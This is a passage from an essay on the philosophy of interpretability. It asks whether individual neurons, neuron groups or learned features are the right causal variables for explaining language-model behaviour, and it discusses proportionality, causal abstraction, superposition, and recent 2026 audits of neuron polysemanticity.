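Neurons do very well on the first two of these. An experimenter can set any neuron to any number and leave the rest of the layer alone, whereas nobody can control interest rates or moods so precisely. Neurons probably do worst on stability, because what one neuron's activation contributes to a feature depends on the activations of the others. For example, an A of 1 means that the text is French and not legal when B is 1, but legal and not French when B is −1.

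It is harder to say whether manipulating a neuron has ambiguous effects. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives total cholesterol as an example of a variable that is unsuitable as a cause. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density and high-density cholesterol, which have different effects on the heart, so "raise the total by ten points" does not specify an experiment. Neuron A is also a sum, but by the formulas above, raising A by 1 and leaving B alone always increases French by half a unit and legal language by half a unit. The intervention is therefore well defined, although it never changes one feature without the other. This makes a neuron a better causal variable than total cholesterol, though still a poor one for explaining behaviour that depends on French alone.

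Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only scientists who want causal explanations, and argues that the choice of variables usually has a more mundane basis. Scientists have to build their models from whatever measurements, data and techniques they have, which Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". We can then say only that the chosen variables are the best of those available. This fits neurons rather well. They come with the network and have exact values, whereas someone has to find features by a method that may go wrong. Availability is a good reason to start with neurons, but it is not evidence that the model's behaviour depends on them one at a time.

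### Can proportionality choose between sets of variables?

If the fault is in the choice of variables, the argument requires proportionality to distinguish good variables from bad ones, and Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't do this.

Suppose we explain the pigeon's peck by a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values of the cause match those of the effect one to one. A variable with the values red and not-red also matches them one to one, so proportionality, as Woodward defines it, gives us no reason to prefer it. The same problem arises with neuron B. If we consider only its values 1 and −1, they match French and not-French one to one, and a single neuron appears to be a proportionate cause.

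The natural way to rule out scarlet and cyan is to require that the values of the cause cover every way the effect might occur or fail to occur, but Franklin-Hall shows that this makes explanations too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, so the best explanation of the peck would be that someone had shown it a red target *or* done one of these other things. An ecologist who explains a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes would likewise have to add floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes.

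Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability as well would not rule out such lists. A long list of causes depends on many background conditions, such as enough light for the pigeon to see the target, which should make it less stable than "red" alone. But we can write each condition into the list next to the cause that needs it. The resulting variable is proportional, covers every case and holds whatever the background conditions, yet it explains almost nothing.

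An equivalent variable for a language model, D, would be 1 for every internal state that leads the model to write "Paris" and 0 for every other state. D fits the behaviour perfectly, and no neuron or feature could score higher, but saying that the model wrote "Paris" because D was 1 explains nothing, since D is defined by that output. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same worry about interpretability in general, because researchers have to define their variables before they can do causal inference, and the inference cannot then validate the definitions.

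McDonald offers part of a reply. Defending proportionality against the charge that it conflicts with common sense, she argues that interventionism already presupposes that a variable's values exclude one another and together cover the possible cases. The scarlet–cyan variable fails the second condition because it has no value for a crimson target. A neuron's activation meets both conditions because it has exactly one value for every token. So we can't consider only the values 1 and −1 of neuron B. Once we include 0, which B takes both when French is absent and when French and legal language are both present, the apparent proportionality disappears.

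The possible cases are also easier to specify for a network than for a pigeon. Franklin-Hall doubts that anyone can limit them in a principled way, but a researcher studying a layer can limit them to the states the layer enters on a stated range of texts.

This still leaves D. Franklin-Hall concludes that we need a further limit on which variables are eligible, and allows that we could then use virtues such as stability to choose among the rest. Franklin-Hall considers one such limit from the philosopher John Campbell, who prefers variables that we can presently manipulate. A similar limit would exclude D, because an experimenter who wanted to set D to 1 would have to pick one of countless internal states, and the definition of D doesn't specify which. Single neurons, groups of neurons and directions in activation space would all remain eligible, since an experimenter can measure each of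 them and set it to a chosen value.

That gives us a shortlist, and we can use proportionality to rank the variables on it. Woodward's notion of omission concerns how much of the pattern of dependence a claim captures, so it applies even when neither variable is a finer version of the other. Neuron A is therefore a disproportionate cause of French output *compared with* (A + B) / 2, because A leaves out a dependence that the combination captures. Calling A disproportionate without comparing it to an alternative has no clear meaning. We also cannot use proportionality to determine whether the best variable is on the shortlist.

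### One neuron or a whole layer

The argument concerns explanations that cite a single neuron, and explanations that cite a group of neurons are much harder to fault. What a layer adds to the residual stream depends only on its neurons' activations, so an explanation that cites all of them loses nothing. In the example, anyone who knows A and B can work out French and legal language exactly.

Franklin-Hall points out that a micro explanation that opens every black box can answer all the questions that a macro explanation can, and some that it cannot, such as what would happen if part of the mechanism broke. This even gives the full set of neurons an advantage. Someone who knows every neuron's activation and how later layers use them can say both what would happen if French were absent and what would happen if neuron B failed, while someone who knows only the amount of French can answer only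 the first question. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, so an explanation of how the layer *computed* French will probably have to mention neurons, even if later layers use only the combination.

A defender of neurons can therefore accept every premise of the argument and cite a group of neurons instead of a single one. This defence would be weak in two situations.

One problem with explaining a model by groups of neurons is that the groups are large. If the model's representation of French depends on a weighted sum of 3,000 activations, we could correctly list all 3,000 neurons with their weights. But that list is a direction in activation space. The explanation would name neurons but rely mostly on the direction, and hardly anyone could follow it neuron by neuron.

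The groups of neurons can also change with context. Suppose the model relies on one set of neurons for French in recipes and on another for French in contracts. An explanation that cites only the first set leaves out what happens in contracts, while one that cites both includes many neurons that do nothing for French in the case at hand. A variable that stayed the same across recipes and contracts would be more stable, and so better by Woodward's criteria.

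If a behaviour depends on the same five neurons every time, neither problem arises, and the objection to neurons is weak for that behaviour. We need experiments to find out how large these groups of neurons actually are.

### Merging variables and recarving them

Causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another, keeps questions of grain apart from questions about variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. A map τ (tau) translates the states of L into states of H, and a map ω (omega) translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The translation is exact if, for every intervention i that it covers,

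τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the two results always agree, the algorithm correctly describes what the network does and what it would do under those interventions.

The two main ways to get from L to H are *constructive abstraction* and *translation*. Constructive abstraction changes the grain by sorting the detailed variables into separate groups, turning each group into one coarser variable, and ignoring some of the differences within it. Translation replaces the variables with a new set that carries exactly the same information. As Geiger and colleagues say, this stays at the same level of granularity.

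The example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is a circuit that checks whether two pairs match in the same way. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A small hand-built network does the same job with eight hidden neurons. Two of them compute

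ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are at 0 when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is at 1 when they differ. B₁ therefore corresponds to whether the two neurons have the same activation. Neither neuron represents B₁ alone, but the pair does, and it shares no neurons with the representation of B₂. In this network, single neurons are the wrong grain, and merging them is enough to fix the problem.

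Translation, by contrast, describes the same circuit with different variables. For example, we can use D₁ and D₂, where D₁ is the same as B₁ but D₂ is the final answer. No information is lost, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Both descriptions have two variables and neither is finer, but they allow different simple interventions. Setting D₂ to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the inputs are, while setting B₂ to 1 makes the output equal to B₁.

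Geiger and colleagues report that when a network is trained on this kind of task instead of built by hand, looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. But a method called Distributed Alignment Search can learn a rotation of the activations after which groups of the new coordinates correspond to the algorithm's variables. Getting from neurons to the algorithm takes a translation, which changes the variables, and then an abstraction, which changes the grain. Merging whole neurons would have covered only the abstraction.

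The same theory also covers polysemantic neurons, which Geiger and colleagues describe as neurons that take part in representing several high-level concepts. In the simplest case, some rotation gives each concept its own axis, as in the example of A and B. Suppose we want to make the legal text French as well, using activations from the French text. Patching in A does nothing, since it is 1 in both texts. Patching in B, or both neurons, turns French on but legal language off. We get the right result only if we rotate first. In the new coordinates, the legal text has legal = 1 and French = 0. We replace its French value with the French text's value of 1, rotate back, and get A = 2 and B = 0, which is correct for a text that is both legal and French. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

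Geiger and colleagues define *modular features* as any variables that we can reach by a translation and then manipulate separately, meaning that the order in which we set two of them makes no difference and that setting one again overrides its earlier value. Both directions at right angles and individual neurons satisfy this definition, and nothing in the theory favours features over neurons. Geiger and colleagues regard the usefulness of any particular decomposition as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

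Superposition fits the theory less neatly, because no rotation can separate all the features at once. Sparse autoencoders can have enough units to represent them separately, but they never reconstruct the activations perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues count them only as approximate transformations. Researchers can still look for one or a few features at a time, each with its own rotation, but the theory's exact guarantees are strongest for features that are only misaligned with the neurons.

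Franklin-Hall's problem also arises for maps between network and algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that if we are lax about which maps we allow, we may find representations too easily. A contorted enough map τ could make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm, much as a contorted enough variable, such as D, fits any behaviour. Rotations are a fairly strict class of maps, which is one reason to prefer them where they work. But Geiger and colleagues do not want to require them, because some features may be reachable only through nonlinear maps.

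### The unit as a hypothesis

If neither proportionality nor causal abstraction determines the unit in advance, researchers have to test their choice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose treating the explanatory object as a hypothesis, whether it is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across a population. They criticise the tendency to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level the researcher's method happened to give good results.

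On their account, the choice of unit is constrained first by the explanandum, which has to be precise enough to show what kind of organization an explanation must capture. Researchers then use evidence from neighbouring levels to test whether the proposed unit is sufficient. A researcher who finds a selective neuron would next check whether the rest of the population still carries the computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across the population would check whether a few neurons explain the behaviour equally well.

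Hu and colleagues note that, in the prefrontal cortex, scientists can still read a task's variables from the population after excluding the neurons that are individually selective for them, so a search for selective neurons would miss much of the organization. But they also note that researchers have found interpretable single units in artificial networks and changed the networks' behaviour by manipulating them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the single neuron is not necessarily the wrong object to study.

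They also recommend revisiting the choice once it is clear which parts of the explanation stay the same across conditions. A circuit's algorithm can remain fairly consistent through training while the components that implement it change. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different individual features that together span much the same subspace. The subspace would then be a more stable variable than any one feature.

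More than one explanation may survive testing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence identifies only a class of explanations that the experiments done so far cannot tell apart. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts a researcher uses, no result from those texts can show whether the model represents them separately. They add that the features a sparse autoencoder finds need not be unique, even if all of them are interpretable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether mechanistic explanations are unique, recommends stricter criteria from causal abstraction and an explicit statement of what the explanation is for.

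Features therefore have to pass the same tests as neurons. We can test the claim that French output depends on (A + B) / 2 by changing that combination while holding (A − B) / 2 fixed and checking whether only the French output changes. We can test the claim that it depends on neuron B in the same way, by changing B while holding A fixed. In the example, the first claim passes and the second fails, because changing B also changes legal language. In a real model, either claim could pass, and the result may differ between behaviours.

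## What showed that neurons respond to unrelated things?

Evidence that built up until 2023 led most interpretability researchers to stop studying neurons one at a time. The two best-known examples come from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. Each of its neurons ends in a ReLU, so we can ask what a single neuron responds to, as we can in a transformer.

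### Cats, cars and dogs in an image classifier

After studying neurons in InceptionV1 for thousands of hours, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thought that the typical one was understandable. Their strongest evidence in *Zoom In* came from a family of neurons that detect curves. Each fires for artificial curves at one orientation, and when a curve is slowly rotated, one neuron stops firing as the next starts. The researchers also wrote a set of weights by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

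Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Responding to varied inputs does not by itself make a neuron polysemantic. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dogs' heads facing left and to dogs' heads facing right, but it has a single function, because the network detects the two views separately and then combines them. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might also have something in common, and decided that they did not. They used feature visualisation, a method that repeatedly adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron fire more. The images it produced for neuron 55 contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature".

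Such neurons were a serious obstacle to understanding a network by reading the weights between its neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can consider these separately.

The second example was a circuit in InceptionV1, where a neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that this neuron's signal went to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, and that the next layer had no car detector of its own. They called this arrangement superposition, and suggested that it saved neurons for more important work. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons because it has to distinguish about a hundred breeds. As long as dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, a later layer can determine which is present.

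This circuit seemed to show both halves of the argument about grain, since each dog neuron also helped represent cars and the car feature was spread over several neurons. It was also harder to dismiss than the cat-and-car neuron, which might have mixed two things because the network had never managed to separate them. Here the network had a clean car neuron and then apparently mixed cars with dogs.

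According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post that reviews this literature, Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that the neurons of image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons, singly and in groups, and measured how much worse the network performed. Neurons with an obvious meaning, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than confusing ones. A researcher who studied only the clear neurons would therefore miss much of what the network relied on, though the result does not show that the confusing neurons were polysemantic.

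### When does a feature get a dimension to itself?

The car circuit suggested that networks use superposition, but nobody knew for certain which features InceptionV1 represented. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem, because the experimenters had chosen the features themselves. Each feature was absent, with a value of 0, with some probability S, its sparsity. Otherwise it took a random value between 0 and 1. If Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the loss was

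L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs. In the network with twenty features and five dimensions, each feature was 70 per cent as important as the one before, so the last mattered about a thousandth as much as the first.

A smaller case shows how sparsity and importance together determine what happens to a feature. Suppose there are two features and one dimension. Feature 1 has an importance of 1, feature 2 has an importance of r, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. We can compare two arrangements:

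- **Drop feature 2.** Feature 1 gets the dimension to itself, and the network always guesses the average value of feature 2. The expected loss is r times the variance of feature 2, or r(p/3 − p²/4).
- **Share the dimension.** As in the earlier example with h = x₁ − x₂, there is no error unless both features are present, which has probability p². Each readout is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that error averages 1/6. The expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6.

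The table gives these losses in ten-thousandths.

| How often each feature is present (p) | Importance of feature 2 (r) | Loss if dropped | Loss if shared | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 833 | 3,333 | Drop |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 308 | 33 | Share |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 17 | Drop |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Share |

Sharing a dimension reduces the loss once the features are rare enough, but a less important feature has to be rarer, because it also causes errors in the feature whose dimension it shares. The two arrangements have equal loss at p = 4r/(2 + 5r), which is 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.02 when the second is a hundredth as important as the first. Training can also find compromises between the two arrangements, so the actual threshold may not be exactly this value.

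The trained toy networks followed a similar pattern. As features became rarer, the most important ones were the last to share a dimension with other features. This also held for a network with eighty features and twenty dimensions.

In some cases the toy networks could also calculate with features in superposition, for example by finding their absolute values. But we can't work out from this how much superposition a language model contains. That depends on how many features are useful for predicting text, how rare they are and how often they occur together. Measuring these would require a list of the model's features, which nobody has.

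Unlike a language model, the basic toy network also has no neurons in the strict sense, because its compressed layer, h = Wx, has no nonlinearity of its own and so its axes are not privileged. It shows how a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, but not whether those features would line up with neurons in a layer that has them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that training penalizes the toy network for any interference that comes through as a positive number, however small, whereas real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts.

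The loss also differs, since the toy networks minimise squared error while a language model learns to give the next token a high probability. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found that the language model's loss can make neurons polysemantic without superposition. To prevent superposition, they trained language models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many of the neurons were still polysemantic.

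They explain why using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even if A and B have nothing in common.

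### Early studies of language models

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Geva and colleagues, in 2020, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. A neuron with several patterns isn't necessarily polysemantic, since the patterns may be related, but the finding suggested that few neurons would have a one-line description.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing on several models from Pythia, a family of open language models. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons when it predicts a property, so it tests how concentrated the information is. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons were polysemantic, but that small combinations of these neurons could pick out a concept cleanly.

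Their result is better evidence against single-neuron explanations than against using neurons in explanations at all. If a handful of neurons is enough to identify a concept, an explanation that cites all of them may be manageable. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model itself uses those neurons to identify the concept.

Bills and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, wanted to explain far more neurons than people could by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They scored each explanation by how much of the variation in the neuron's activation it captured. Only 5,203 explanations, about 1.7 per cent, captured more than half. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, gives the same percentage in his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already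 Clean* as the share of neurons that were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

But polysemanticity is only one possible cause of a low score. GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern. The neuron may have a single function that is hard to describe in a sentence, or the explanation may fit its strong activations and fail on the many weak ones. The observer may also not know the concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see its activation rise when the system warmed up and also when two gases mixed, and might conclude that the direction was polysemantic.

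The study by Bricken and colleagues influenced later research the most, because it offered an alternative to neurons as well as evidence against them. They trained a one-layer transformer with only 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of varied text. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text, which have no obvious connection. They then trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and compared the features in one dictionary of 4,096 with the neurons.

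For this comparison, a human rater scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The team's rough standard for "quite interpretable" was a score above 8. The features scored much higher than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata explains meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

This result is striking, but the test was about as hard as one could set for neurons. The model had only 512 neurons to process everything from Korean to computer code, and no later layers that could separate a mixture. A larger model has far more neurons to divide the work between. A score of 0 is also weaker evidence than it may appear, since failing to find any pattern is different from finding several unrelated ones. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is clearer evidence of polysemanticity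 than the median score, but it is only one neuron.

### Judging a neuron by what excites it

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a neuron can change with the dataset researchers use to study it. For example, a neuron might respond to any mention of something being first. The sentences that activate it most strongly might all be about explorers and inventors in an encyclopedia, but about winners in a collection of sports reports. A researcher who used only one of these sources would give the neuron too narrow a label, while one who used both might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

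Examples of this kind can make a neuron with many functions look as if it has only one, if the dataset contains only one kind of text that activates it. They can also make a neuron with a single general function look as if it responds to unrelated things.

Most of these studies have this weakness in some form, because they judge a neuron mainly by the inputs that excite it. Sparse probing starts from a property instead, but it too measures how the neuron's activation relates to the input. A rater who sees only the texts that excite a neuron has no direct evidence of what its output vector does. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds to the *Titanic* but also seemed to respond in some unrelated contexts. In many of these, the next word turned out to be "boat". The tool that flagged them as unrelated had used only the preceding words.

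Shone and Dunlap (2026) make the same criticism of the earlier work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. That year, they and others who examined what neurons contribute to a model's output found far less mixing. The earlier observations were still correct, since the neurons did fire on those texts. But the earlier studies could not settle whether texts that look unrelated to us are also unrelated in the way the model uses them, and the argument about grain depends on the answer.

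The age and size of the models also matter. GPT-2 dates from 2019, the Bricken model had one layer, and Geva's was small. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their explanations, and models have improved a great deal since then. The 1.7 per cent therefore describes what GPT-4 could explain in GPT-2, and should not be quoted as the share of neurons in language models that have one meaning.

### Cammarata's second look

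In 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that both of the paper's famous examples were misread. He now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao 高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. They changed the visualisation method so that it had to excite the neuron in the way real photographs do, and looked at what suppressed the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water from a fireboat all excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

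The old method searched for whatever made the neuron fire most. Cammarata's team thinks the original images showed whiskers and fur because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs. Networks also process such images along largely different paths from natural photographs, which is a separate reason to distrust them. The new reading also covers foxes and flames, which "cats and cars" did not. A complete account would have to explain the furry cat legs too. The most convincing test would vary the shape and the animal separately, using round cats and V shapes that aren't part of any particular object.

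According to Gao, the dog neurons respond to objects that are symmetrical and face the camera. Cammarata's team traced signals through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the car's signal passes through these neurons because a car, like a dog, can face the camera. The signal then continues to the parts of the network that classify cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the particular combination in which the network was supposed to have stored the car. He also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind, so much of the early case for superposition in real networks rested on a single example.

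If these readings are right, neither example shows a network packing unrelated things together. But the readings only partly rescue single-neuron explanations. A neuron that detects only V-shapes can be just as active for a cat's face as for the front of a car. It may help explain why the network treated an image as showing something pointed rather than round, but it is too coarse to explain why the network answered "cat" rather than "car", whether or not we call it polysemantic.

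The same applies to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, his explanation for most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains. He describes a language-model neuron that began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, so the mixture isn't arbitrary, and knowing the history makes the neuron much easier to understand. But we still can't tell from its activation which of the three is present.

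### What the retrained networks imply

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. According to Gao, researchers had thought that only about 5 per cent of the neurons in the original network's last layer were understandable. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He concludes that the original's deep layers were confusing because they had learned badly, and that weak tools made them look worse.

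This is better evidence against superposition than rereading two examples. If InceptionV1 had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, a network with the same number of neurons and the same task should have mixed them too. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader categories instead of to more unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has many neurons for different kinds of car.

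His most extreme experiment, as Gao describes it, cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one of them did the work of ten separate curve detectors. This counts less against superposition than it seems to, because curves are present in almost every photograph, and the toy networks didn't use superposition for common features either, but dropped the less important ones. Rare features would be a better test. The last layer comes closer to providing one, because its neurons respond to particular kinds of object.

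*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the orientations individual neurons cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. If the network uses the additional detectors, at least some of its features are combinations of neurons, even in the layers where single neurons are easiest to understand.

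The image results show that a network can look highly polysemantic for reasons unrelated to a shortage of neurons, so researchers can no longer treat the two *Zoom In* examples as conclusive. But the results don't show that language models are like the retrained InceptionV1. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, while a language model has to predict text about almost anything, including many names and facts that each come up very rarely. Superposition is most useful for rare features like these. A language model's training loss may also favor polysemantic neurons, as in the example with four contexts, and improving the deep layers would not change that.

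*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His case about language models rests on separate audits of their neurons. The image experiments mainly give a reason to carry out such audits rather than assume they will fail.

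## Do neurons have one job when judged by their effects?

Three studies of language models from October and November 2026 examine a neuron's effects on the rest of the model as well as the texts that activate it. They challenge one half of the argument, the claim that a neuron is too coarse. If a typical neuron does only one job, we may be able to tell from its activation what the argument implies we can't.

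### Cammarata's audit of neuron poles

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

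These figures are hard to compare with the 1.7 per cent from 2023 because the older study measured how well descriptions fitted whole neurons, while Cammarata counts the jobs of each pole. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of these have two jobs in total. Counting by pole is still fair because the sign of the activation shows which pole is active, so an explanation can cite "the neuron was strongly negative" as easily as "the neuron was active".

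Cammarata says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron activates strongly for Donald Trump, but also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. The *Titanic* neuron activates weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

There is also more than one way to choose which activations to count. Suppose a neuron's activation peaks at 10, exceeds 5 on one token in 10,000, and exceeds 0.5 on three tokens in 100. If we count everything above half the maximum, we may find only references to the *Titanic*. If we count the top 3 per cent of tokens, we include 300 times as many, probably with many references to other steamships. Cammarata prefers to set the cut-off to suit each neuron's range rather than apply one rule to all of them. That seems sensible for describing a neuron, but it makes the cut-off a matter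 of judgement, so another team could get a different percentage from the same model.

Cammarata estimates that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, based only on strong activations in the small samples he has examined more closely. This is a weaker claim than saying that each has one job, because a neuron with three related jobs is not an arbitrary mixture either. He thinks it matters little for interpretability whether we count, for example, closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two, but it can matter a great deal for proportionality. A neuron that responds to an idiom in both French and Spanish may explain why the model recognised an idiom, but it is too coarse to explain why the model replied in French rather than Spanish.

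Even a complete list of jobs would leave much unexplained. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, since we can know what each part of an engine does without knowing how the parts together produce a particular noise.

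### Why do related things share a neuron?

Cammarata thinks the important question is why things share a neuron. His answer is recursive generalization, which is how one neuron went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". He compares a growing neuron to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. The idea goes back to a 2021 paper he co-wrote on image-and-text models, but he had not yet watched neurons grow during training. He says that this is now easier, and that he finds the same pattern everywhere he has looked.

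Recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions. Under superposition, a network has many almost equally good ways to combine rare features, so we can learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron. If Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, each new trigger is related to an old one. For example, "iy" and "diy" share letters, and "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning.

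A short chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a researcher who already knows a neuron's triggers can usually think of a story that links them. One fair test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot from an early stage of training before looking at the later stages. Another would be to show raters pairs of triggers, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and compare how often they find a link in each kind.

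Whether the mixture harms an explanation depends on how the model uses it. "Diy" and "do it yourself" call for similar continuations, so it doesn't matter if a neuron responds to both in the same way. The "iy" in "Riyadh" calls for a different continuation. If it also excites the neuron strongly, the neuron is too coarse, even if its triggers have a natural history connecting them.

### Grouping firings by circuit

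Tigges and colleagues first ask what a neuron computes, then whether the texts that activate it are similar in meaning. For each of a neuron's strong firings, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected. They cluster these small circuits and call each cluster a mode. Two firings belong to the same mode if the neuron received and passed on its signal in much the same way, even if the texts look unrelated.

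Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one mode that matters overwhelmingly more than the others. The rest have a few identifiable modes. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" share their last three letters. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Grouping the same kind of evidence by meaning gives a different result. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, used a second model to represent each excerpt's meaning as a vector, and sorted the vectors into five clusters. A language model then wrote a label for each cluster. They scored a neuron as more polysemantic when its five labels were less similar. By this method, a neuron in GPT-2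 XL that earlier researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responded to several different things, including quantities and indefinite articles.

Those two may have more in common than their labels suggest, because "three" and "a" both signal that a noun is coming. A neuron that helps predict nouns could respond to both. Clustering by circuit might therefore group them, although clustering by meaning would separate them. Clustering by circuit can also separate two texts on the same topic, if they activate the neuron by different routes and the model uses the result differently.

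Kopf and colleagues also tested their labels by having a language model write new texts to fit each one and measuring how often these activated the neuron more strongly than random texts did, where chance is 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, and the mean over all five was 0.65. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.71 and 0.52, so most of the labels predicted activation barely better than chance. This is possibly because the method considers only positive activations, while Llama's gated neurons can act through negative ones. Using five clusters for every neuron may also split meanings that belong together. With more clusters, the best label's score rose but the average fell.

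Modes help defend neurons, but they do less to defend explanations that cite only one neuron. The Colorado neuron adds the same vector to the stream in both modes, except for its size and sign. If later layers use that vector for a state on one occasion and a storm on another, something else in the stream must distinguish the two cases. Saying that the neuron was "in its Colorado mode" therefore also cites the other neurons in the circuit. This is a neuron-basis explanation, a kind that the argument about grain did not rule out.

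### Predicting when a neuron will fire

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons in words by running experiments on each one. A separate judge model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95 per cent accuracy "vs random text". Models also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons.

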